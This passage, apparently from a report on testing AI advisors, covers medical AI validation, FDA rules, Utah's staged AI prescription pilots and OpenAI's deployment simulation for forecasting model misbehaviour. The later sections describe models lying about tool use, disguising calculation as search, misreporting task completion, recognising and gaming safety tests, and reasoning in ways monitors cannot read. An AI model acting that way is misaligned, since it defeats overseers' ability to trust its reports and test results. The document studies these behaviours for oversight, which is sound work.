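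Company type matters even more than validation. Publicly listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Their recalled devices were also more likely to lack validation. Lee and colleagues adjusted for whether the company was listed, the medical specialty and whether authorization came before 2020. They did not adjust for how many units the company had sold or whether the device was a whole machine or only software.

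An invented example shows how much that could matter. Suppose that 12% of machines with built-in AI have a recall and 4% of software-only products do, regardless of testing. If machines make up 80% of the untested devices and 30% of the tested ones, the recall rates are:

- untested: 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 4% = 10.4%
- tested: 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 4% = 6.4%

This kind of confounding could produce an odds ratio of 1.7 even if testing made no difference. That is close to the lower end of the study's confidence interval, so the confounding could explain part of the link but would have to be stronger to explain all of it.

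Even if the link is causal, it is little help in choosing a tier. Among devices with at least one recall, those with retrospective validation averaged 1.9 recalls, those with prospective validation averaged 2.0, and untested ones averaged 3.4. The numbers are small, but they show no sign that prospective tests prevented more recalls than retrospective ones.

### Skill lost while the advisor is working

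Tests before release normally score the advisor alone or people using it, so they can't detect a harm that builds up over months and appears when the advisor is off.

Sánchez describes a study of doctors who had begun using AI routinely to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before they started using AI. They may have come to rely on the AI's prompts and searched less carefully. But this was a single before-and-after comparison without randomization, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could also explain the drop. Sánchez classes the result as a signal that needs further testing, which seems right.

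Even if the whole drop is real, the AI could still do more good than harm. Suppose it is on for a share a of colonoscopies, where it raises detection by g, while detection falls by d in the rest. The overall change is

a × g − (1 − a) × d

In one trial of 1,058 patients, AI raised detection from 20.3% to 29.1%, a gain (g) of 8.8 points. With the loss of skill (d) at 6 points, the two effects cancel out when doctors use the AI in about 41% of procedures. A clinic that used it in nearly all procedures would have a higher detection rate overall, provided that the loss of skill didn't also weaken the doctors' work with the AI. A doctor who trained with AI and then moved to a clinic without it would have a lower detection rate.

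A trial could measure this by following doctors for a year and then having them work without the advisor on randomly chosen days. If that seemed unfair to patients, researchers could test the doctors on recorded procedures instead. They would need to give the same test to doctors who had never used the advisor, since skills can change for other reasons.

### The record of each tier

Expert review of notes is a process measure that can be part of several tiers, but it has its own row here because researchers often rely on it.

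| Tier or measure | What it has predicted | What it has missed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective validation, including exams and reader studies | How well Google's mammography software ranked new scans (AUC of 0.98 on old and new scans) | Chatbot users' poor results; CAD's lack of benefit in US clinics | Good evidence that a high score does not ensure a benefit; little on how often it is right |
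| External validation | The first Epic Sepsis Model's weak results at some other hospitals | The same model's much better result at another hospital; effects on patients | Moderate for accuracy, almost none for outcomes |
| Silent mode | Faults in data and thresholds that would have disrupted use, as with the hydronephrosis model | How staff respond to the advice | Weak, since teams repair the faults before anyone can see their effects in use |
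| Simulation | Better glucose control from automated insulin dosing | How real people use chatbots | Moderate for physical systems, poor for simulated people |
| Expert review of notes | Better documentation | The lack of a clear benefit in Kenya and Nigeria | Moderate, from two programmes |
| Randomized trial | More cancers found with modern mammography AI, as in studies without randomization | CAD's poor results in US clinics, after a favourable British trial; possible loss of skill | Strongest for effects during the trial, limited for later use or other settings |

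## What regulators require today, and Utah's licences in stages

Most medical AI reaches US hospitals without a prospective test of any kind, because the law seldom requires one. A company that wants to sell AI as a medical device can take one of three routes through the FDA:

- 510(k) clearance is for a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions.
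- De Novo review is for a new type of device with low to moderate risk and no predicate.
- Premarket approval is for devices that could seriously injure someone, and it usually takes a clinical trial.

Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 1995 to July 2023, 668 took the first route, 20 took the second and three took the third. The public summaries of those decisions describe little testing on live patients.

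| Evidence in the FDA's public summary | Devices (of 691) |
|---|---|
| A sensitivity figure | 166 (24.0%) |
| A prospective study | 53 (7.7%) |
| A randomized trial | 6 (0.9%) |
| Patient outcomes, such as survival | 3 (0.4%) |

The share with a randomized trial rises to 1.6% among the 368 devices whose summaries mention a study design. Some companies probably did more testing than their summaries show, a problem that also affects Lee and colleagues' study of recalls.

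Clearance by similarity makes sense for small changes. A company that improves the display on a scanner shouldn't have to repeat a trial. But small differences can add up over several generations of devices. Suppose each new fracture detector is allowed to be two percentage points less sensitive than the earlier device it is compared with. If the first detector catches 90% of fractures, its fifth successor could pass every comparison and catch only 80%. About a third of the AI devices cleared this way descend from devices that contained no AI, so the original evidence may concern a very different technology.

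The FDA also lets developers agree in advance on which updates they may make and how they will test them, under a "predetermined change control plan". A similar arrangement would suit AI Consult.

### Software that needs no clearance

Some advisors don't need the FDA's permission at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The law firm Covington lists the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

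1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic device.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not mainly rely on the software.

These criteria treat familiar advisors very differently.

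| Advisor | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Software that reads mammograms | A device, because it analyses images |
| A chatbot that advises someone at home | Not exempt, because the user is not a health professional |
| A sepsis alert | Probably not exempt, because the decision is urgent |
| A tool that comments on a clinician's notes | Possibly exempt, if the clinician can check its reasons |

The FDA requires no evidence for an exempt tool, not even a retrospective test. The exemption is based on the assumption that professionals who can check the advice will do so well enough to catch its mistakes. But radiologists who could see the mammograms still accepted wrong suggestions, and the Kenyan clinicians often didn't act on good advice. Letting professionals review a tool's reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how they use its advice.

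### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on the exemption. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The old guidance had in effect pushed developers to offer a list of options even when only one made sense. The FDA now intends not to apply the device rules to single-recommendation software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is enforcement discretion, so the product may still legally be a device. Covington points out that the new guidance doesn't explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate.

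Lawyers disagree about how much else changed. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift, partly because the FDA removed urgent decisions and automation bias from its discussion of the third criterion. Covington sees no fundamental change and notes that the FDA moved the limit on urgent decisions to the fourth criterion. Covington seems right about urgency, since a sepsis alert is no easier to exempt than before. Removing the discussion of automation bias is harder to justify, because that bias is one of the best-documented ways a professional's review can fail.

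The next day, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD): Clinical Evaluation*. It had asked developers to show that the software's output is related to the medical condition, that the software computes the output correctly, and that using the output achieves its purpose in the intended patients. Guidance doesn't bind companies, so the withdrawal didn't change the legal requirements, but it removed a general account of what clinical evidence for software should cover.

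The new guidance doesn't discuss AI specifically or offer any new policy on chatbots for patients. The FDA says only that its existing policies still apply to software for patients that meets the definition of a device. Covington lists AI-generated prescription renewals among the products whose regulatory treatment remains unclear. Utah announced a programme for such renewals on the day the guidance came out.

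### The EU and the UK

The EU has no matching exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Its Medical Device Regulation usually requires an independent certifier, called a notified body, to examine software that informs diagnosis or treatment before it can be sold. The manufacturer must write a clinical evaluation and keep it up to date. That evaluation can rest on retrospective data, so an EU certificate doesn't mean the software was tested in a randomized trial either. Besides its powers over general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as human oversight and record-keeping.

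The UK separates permission to sell a product from advice on whether to buy it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on what is worth paying for, publishes evidence standards for digital products. It expects more from a product that diagnoses or guides treatment than from one that books appointments. For a product that diagnoses or guides treatment, the developer should have a good study of the claimed benefit in a setting relevant to the UK, evidence from real use, and a plan to track performance. Meeting these standards comes closer than US clearance to showing whether people make better decisions. But the standards are not a legal condition of sale, so their effect depends on whether buyers insist on them.

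### How an AI renews a prescription in Utah

Utah has gone further than the FDA's routes by letting software make prescribing decisions, and it gives the software more independence in stages. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend a rule for one company's product for up to 12 months if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived those requirements and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

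The first company was Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a video-visit service. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves who they are and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
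2. The software checks a prescription database for a more recent version, and passes the case to a physician if it finds one.
3. It asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician.

The software may renew only the medicines on an agreed list of nearly 200, from allergy tablets to blood thinners. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

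The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it is sent. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

### Patients, prescriptions or drug classes

Published accounts of the 250 threshold differ because the terms have changed. The signed agreement counts 250 patients in total, whereas *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, counts 250 renewals in each drug class. Under the current terms, described in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines moves to the second phase separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. (The *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions,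 but the agreement uses the word "patients".)

The change makes the test much stronger. Suppose patients are spread evenly over nine groups of medicines. Under the old terms, each group would have had about 28 cases when the software was released from prior approval. Even if all 28 were clean, the true rate of harm in that group could have been as high as 10%. With 250 clean cases in each group, the upper limit on that rate is 1.2%.

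Grouping solves only part of the problem. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban, which are powerful blood thinners. If the office uses those classes as its groups, 250 prescriptions could be mostly for aspirin and provide little information about the more dangerous drugs. The office has also removed butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from Doctronic's list.

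### Legion and Nolla

Legion Health's pilot, which covers renewals of psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, follows the same pattern but adds pass marks. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement lists agreement with physicians among its benchmarks but sets no number for it.

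Nolla Health's AI is riskier in principle because it diagnoses patients and starts new treatment. The state allows it to treat only mild and moderate acne in adults, and to prescribe only creams and gels. It may not treat anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding, or prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check weekly samples.

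The state's own description is stricter in some respects. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that in the first stage of such pilots, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To advance, the AI must reach at least 95% agreement and miss no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a fixed rule that halts the software, for example when a patient is pregnant. The second stage requires weekly reviews, and the third requires monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. The state's description is the better guide to what regulators expect, though it covers a category of pilots and not Nolla alone.

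| | Doctronic, as signed | Legion | Nolla, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Sampling | 5–10% a month | Random, monthly | Weekly |
| Agreement required to advance | No number | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, by the state's account |

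Companies can also return to an earlier stage. In a pilot like Nolla's, the company must report a severe adverse event or critical failure to the state within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving everything. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that its AI causes, which gives the company a financial reason to find faults early.

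### What a clean run through the stages would show

The stages are small enough for the rule of three to be informative.

| Clean cases | Highest plausible rate of harm | If reviewers notice only half of harms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Many patients already accept a 3% or higher rate of skin irritation from an acne cream, but few doctors would tolerate a 1.2% rate of dangerous blood-thinner renewals, which would mean up to 120 in every 10,000. Utah's office says that it requires more evidence when the risk is higher, but the stages are the same size for Legion's psychiatric medicines and Doctronic's much more varied list.

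In the first phase, a physician reviews the AI's recommendation and makes the final decision, so a clean case shows only that the physician saw nothing dangerous in it. It doesn't show that a patient took the medicine on the AI's authority and came to no harm. The second phase comes closer to showing that, but a review soon after the prescription goes out can't detect a side effect that takes months to develop.

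Sampling can easily miss rare harm. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and one of them is dangerous. A 10% sample has a one-in-ten chance of including it. Over a year at that rate, reviewers would have about a 72% chance of seeing at least one of the 12 dangerous renewals, or about 46% with a 5% sample. Setting the sample size as a percentage also gives small pilots too few cases to check. At 10%, a pilot with 200 renewals a month would produce just 20, and 20 clean cases would still be consistent with a harm rate of up to 14%. The state could instead require a minimum number of reviews per drug group and sample the riskiest medicines more heavily.

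### Does agreement with physicians measure safety?

Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim at launch that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The figure comes from a study, co-written by Doctronic's chief executive, of 500 past urgent-care video visits. The treatment plans aligned in 99.2% of cases, but the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81%. The study was retrospective and did not test whether the AI could safely renew a long-term prescription. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that a March 2026 analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* also found limited evidence from before the launch.

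The pilot itself produced a lower number. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* summarises the state's data.

| The AI's decision | Share of cases | Physician agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | 91% |
| Refer to a physician | 28% | 69% |
| Both together | 100% | about 85% |

In every 1,000 requests, physicians would therefore have wanted more information, such as a lab result, before approving about 65 of the renewals that the AI recommended, and would have found about 87 referrals unnecessary. Doctronic would have failed if the state had held it to Legion's 98% pass mark and measured agreement in the same way.

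That doesn't show that the AI is unsafe. A missing blood test may matter much more for one drug than for another. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, described the disagreements in about the first three months after launch as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The office had received no reports of serious incidents. But Doctronic supplied the analysis of those disagreements, so an independent panel should check it.

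High agreement would not show that the AI is safe either. If 99% of people who ask for a renewal should get one, software that approved everybody would agree with a careful physician 99% of the time while approving every dangerous request. Utah guards against this by requiring Doctronic to report agreement on approvals and refusals separately, and by requiring pilots like Nolla's to catch every hard stop. The second requirement is probably better because it tracks a specific dangerous mistake, but it covers only dangers already written into the rules.

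Chance also affects whether an AI passes. Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests, and an AI whose true agreement rate was 97% would still pass about one time in eight. Every disagreement counts the same, whether it is a needless delay or an overdose.

The reviewing physician mostly sees what the AI collected. If the software never asked about fainting, or the patient misunderstood the question, the record looks complete and the physician approves it. Expert reviewers in Kenya and Nigeria had the same difficulty with clinicians' notes. A physician who has approved 200 sensible renewals in a row may also stop reading them carefully.

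A company could test its reviewers by adding cases with known faults, such as a drug interaction, to the queue. If physicians caught 30 of 50, the share of faults caught, s in the formula 3/(ns), would be about 0.6, and 1,000 clean reviews would put the upper bound on the rate of harm at 0.5% instead of 0.3%. Having some patients speak to a physician who hasn't seen the AI's record would test for missing information, which planted cases can't do. Comparing the decisions of Nolla's two independent physicians also shows how often doctors disagree. If two physicians agree on only 92% of cases, requiring 98% agreement with the AI makes little sense.

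None of this replaces tracking what happens to patients. Doctronic must report adverse outcomes it becomes aware of, but a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company. There is also no comparison group, and the state acknowledges it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

A randomized trial could supply that evidence fairly cheaply if it measured something common, such as gaps in treatment. If 20% of patients run out of their medicine under the usual process and the AI cuts that to 15%, a trial would need about 1,800 people in total to detect the difference. Showing that the AI halved a 0.5% rate of serious harm would take about 19,000 people. Utah could therefore find out whether the service helps patients keep taking their medicine long before it could find out whether it reduces serious harm.

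### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on April 20, 2026, asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a doctor has to check for side effects and new interactions, adjust the dose and decide whether the medicine still works. Without this review, patients might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

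The state refused the next day. The main reason given in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) is that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. The letter adds that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI asks about the matters the board listed, and that the state can cancel the agreement at any time. It also says the board's role is advisory.

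The reply is a good argument against an immediate suspension, but it doesn't address the board's main objection, which was to renewals without a physician's assessment. The later phases are meant to allow such renewals. Safe operation while a physician approves everything is weak evidence about what will happen once the physician stops. The state would need to show how many dangerous recommendations the physicians had caught.

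The board's letter compares the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient at every renewal, but Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is common, the AI's questions might catch problems that the current system misses. Neither side gave figures on how often doctors in Utah reassess patients before a renewal, or how often their renewals cause harm. Those figures would do more to settle the dispute than another agreement rate.

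The objection still had some effect. The board now has a working group that discusses pilots with the state, and new proposals will also go to outside evaluators.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

Utah's stages resemble a doctor's training. Bressman and co-authors (2025) and Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) proposed licensing clinical AI in much the same way as clinicians. The attraction is that regulators follow what a licensed practitioner does over time, whereas for FDA clearance they mostly examine a product before sale. Utah already has counterparts to much of the system in these proposals.

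| For a doctor | Counterpart in Utah | How well the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing exams | Tests on past cases | Poorly, since exam scores hardly predicted how chatbot users would do |
| Supervised practice | Physicians approve the first cases | Partly, since supervisors see mainly what the AI recorded |
| Limits on what one may treat | A fixed list of medicines and patients | Well, because software can enforce the limits |
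| Renewal of the licence | A 12-month term | Partly, because an update can change the AI overnight |
| Loss of the licence | The state can end the agreement | Well, because the company can switch off every copy at once |

Exams work well enough for doctors because someone who can answer hard questions about diabetes has usually learned to ask a vomiting patient about it. Hua and colleagues found that chatbots often haven't learned to ask. An AI licence would therefore have to rely less on exams and more on supervised cases. It should also name the software version it covers.

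The other important difference is scale. A careless doctor harms that doctor's own patients, but a fault in a licensed AI could affect every patient in the state with a similar case on the same day. This is a reason to increase the number of patients gradually, even after an AI has passed its supervised stage. Utah's agreements mostly set how many cases physicians must review rather than how many patients the AI may serve.

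A 2026 article in *JAMA* argues against mandatory physician oversight of clinical AI. Part of the case for that view is practical. According to Dinsmore, Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, and two minutes of review by a physician earning $120 an hour would cost the same amount. Mandatory review would also require doctors' time for a service meant to relieve a shortage of doctors.

Oversight may not improve decisions either. GPT-4 did better alone on written diagnostic cases than physicians did with its help. But physicians in the sepsis experiment and judges in Dane County did better than they would have by always following the advice. Whether a human reviewer helps seems to depend on the task, so a law that always or never requires one would be wrong for some tasks.

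Whether physicians should check the AI's prescription renewals depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many of its mistakes physicians catch and how much harm each mistake would do. If one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous and physicians catch half of those, they must check 2,000 renewals to prevent one dangerous renewal. At two minutes each, that takes about 67 hours. This is hard to justify for an acne cream that might irritate the skin, but may well be worthwhile for a blood thinner that could cause a fatal bleed.

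## How well tests of general-purpose AI forecast its conduct

Doctronic's software is allowed to renew only the medicines on an agreed list, so Utah can work out in advance which kinds of cases to check. A general-purpose model such as ChatGPT has no such list. People ask it about rashes, tax returns and broken databases, and no test set covers everything they will ask.

New versions also arrive quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed ten weeks later. Patient enrolment alone took longer than that in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult.

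Language models can also recognise that they are probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that does so may behave differently than in ordinary use, and then the test result is a poor forecast. This problem doesn't arise with a sepsis model, which computes the same score for a patient whether or not anyone is testing it.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers usually test conduct with prompts that someone wrote by hand or picked because they had caused trouble before. Such prompts can show that a model is capable of misbehaving, but not how often it will. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation tries to forecast the frequency. It works in six steps, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

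1. Researchers take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model, strip out identifying details and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. They delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
3. The new, unreleased model writes its own reply.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before, and the researchers add any they find to their list.
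5. Another model grades every reply for each behaviour on the list. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast, and the researchers then freeze both the forecast and the grading instructions.
6. After release, they grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The first five steps resemble a silent run, in which the advisor answers real requests but no user sees its output. Because real people wrote the messages, the method avoids simulated users, which proved misleading in the chatbot experiment by Bean and colleagues. The sixth step measures predictive validity directly, which nobody seems to have done across a range of medical advisors.

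Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four versions of GPT-5. They tracked 20 behaviours, including forbidden sexual content and lying about tool use. The sample excluded business customers, programmers who reach the model through their own software, and any conversation with an attached file, so the results may not apply to those uses.

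### Predicting the direction of change

Before a release, a developer most wants to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared their method with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They counted a change as large if the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The comparison covers only forbidden content because the difficult prompts cover nothing else.

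| New model | Large changes | Simulation predicted the direction | Difficult prompts predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| All | 13 | 12 | 7 |

This is a good result, though the simulation's 12 to 7 lead is less secure than it looks. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where that test gave every version a score of 0.0% and so predicted no change. On the other ten changes, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times. Also, nine of the 13 changes come from the two older releases, whose real rates were already available when the researchers ran the simulation.

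For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The revised forecasts were still blind to the outcome, but they were finished too late to guide a decision about the release.

### Predicting the rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. The correlation was calculated on a logarithmic scale, where a twofold error counts the same for a rare behaviour as for a common one. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

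A high correlation is easier to get than it sounds, because some of the behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, and the common ones mostly stay common from one version to the next. Copying the previous model's rates would give a high correlation too. Williams and colleagues therefore compared their method with a forecast made this way for GPT-5.4.

| Behaviours | Number | Simulation closer than copying the old rate |
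|---|---|---|
| Changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 11 | 8 |
| Changed by less | 9 | 3 |
| All | 20 | 11 |

Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66, where researchers usually want a value below 0.05). It did better on behaviours that changed a lot, but a developer doesn't know in advance which ones will. However, copying the old rates can never give warning of a change.

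The evidence that the simulation forecasts rates better than the difficult prompts do is also weak. The March forecasts showed no significant advantage (p = 0.13), while the April ones showed a clear one (p = 0.006). The researchers then found an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were, and correcting it left p at 0.047. They had seen the outcomes by then, so they don't treat the corrected result as confirmation.

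The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns (replies by the model) for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but most of the largest errors appeared in this test. They probably arose because the simulation generated replies with different software from the public service, not because users had begun asking for different things. Without the software difference, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers have since fixed the software, and the next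 releases will show whether the large errors go away.

The rate at which a model shows a given behaviour also changes after release. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models, partly because OpenAI kept changing the model's standing instructions. A forecast that was accurate in the first month may therefore be wrong by the fourth, even if the model itself stays the same.

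### How rare a behaviour can the simulation find?

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A service that handled a billion messages a day could have nearly 5,000 such cases daily that the forecast would miss. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

The limit is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of, because someone has to notice them first. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times among about 700,000 real replies. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. A behaviour has to be common enough to appear 20 times on average before the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times drops to 0.5%.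 The threshold is therefore

20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.003%

or about one reply in 35,000. The rule of three would give a limit nearly seven times lower, but it assumes that a reviewer recognises a single case on sight.

The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations. When the researchers applied it to a simulation of GPT-5.1, it detected calculator hacking, a behaviour new to that version, so OpenAI could have known about the behaviour before releasing GPT-5.1. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew was there.

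Old conversations also can't contain requests that only a new ability would prompt, such as requests for bank transfers if the new version is the first that can make them. OpenAI presents the method as an addition to tests that deliberately provoke rare and serious failures. That makes sense because measuring a one-in-a-million harm from ordinary traffic would take many millions of replies, while a tester can set up the dangerous situation directly.

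### When the model can use tools

Replaying a chat is simple because the model only has to write text. Replaying the work of an AI agent that edits files and sends network requests is harder, because the agent may take hundreds of steps and each depends on what the last one returned. Giving an unreleased agent real tools could also cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They drew on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent, and gave the simulator four aids: the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They then asked a separate model to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the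 time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-5.4 was both the imitator and the judge, so it may have missed its own mistakes. The imitator's most useful aid is the record of past responses, which it can copy if the new agent does what the old one did. The record helps least where it matters most, when the new agent tries something its predecessor never tried and the imitator has to invent a response. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. That test checks realism, which is easier than forecasting how a different agent will act.

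### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay its users' private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used the same method to replay about 100,000 of the million conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share.

| | OpenAI's recent conversations | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
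| Average error in the forecast rate | factor of 1.75 | factor of 2.44 |
| Correlation with real rates, logarithmic scale | 0.91 | 0.65 |

The two correlations cover slightly different sets of models, so they are only roughly comparable. WildChat data also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use that to decide what to examine more closely, but hardly to approve a release.

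Forecasts from the public data were very inaccurate for six behaviours typical of agents, such as misreporting how much of a task the model had completed. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. WildChat is a poor source for them because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also had an OpenAI model grade replies by 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misconduct in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. Ordinary chats may reveal something about how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or, as Sheahan and Carroll suggest, Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults such as making things up. In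 the second case, neither ranking would help a buyer much in predicting rare and dangerous conduct.

### Models that recognise a test

Replayed conversations have another advantage, which is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled the conversation a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
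| Reasoned about being overseen | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |
| Reasoned that its alignment was being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1–27% (alignment tests only) |

The model mostly recognised tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests seem to have come from users who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

GPT-5.2 is now several versions old, and later models show more signs of being aware that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published new findings on December 2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning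 that the evaluators were reading it. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting any differently. Anthropic tries to measure how often the suspicion does affect behavior, using tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that these tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the conversations in an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. In the post, cheema criticizes Anthropic for not reporting whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because readers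 can't tell from the 43% alone how to correct the other results. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes.

Awareness may also become harder to detect. Researchers often look for it in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and graders use the same text to judge whether a false statement was a lie. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make such checks possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. For example, without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes.

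### What awareness does to a test score

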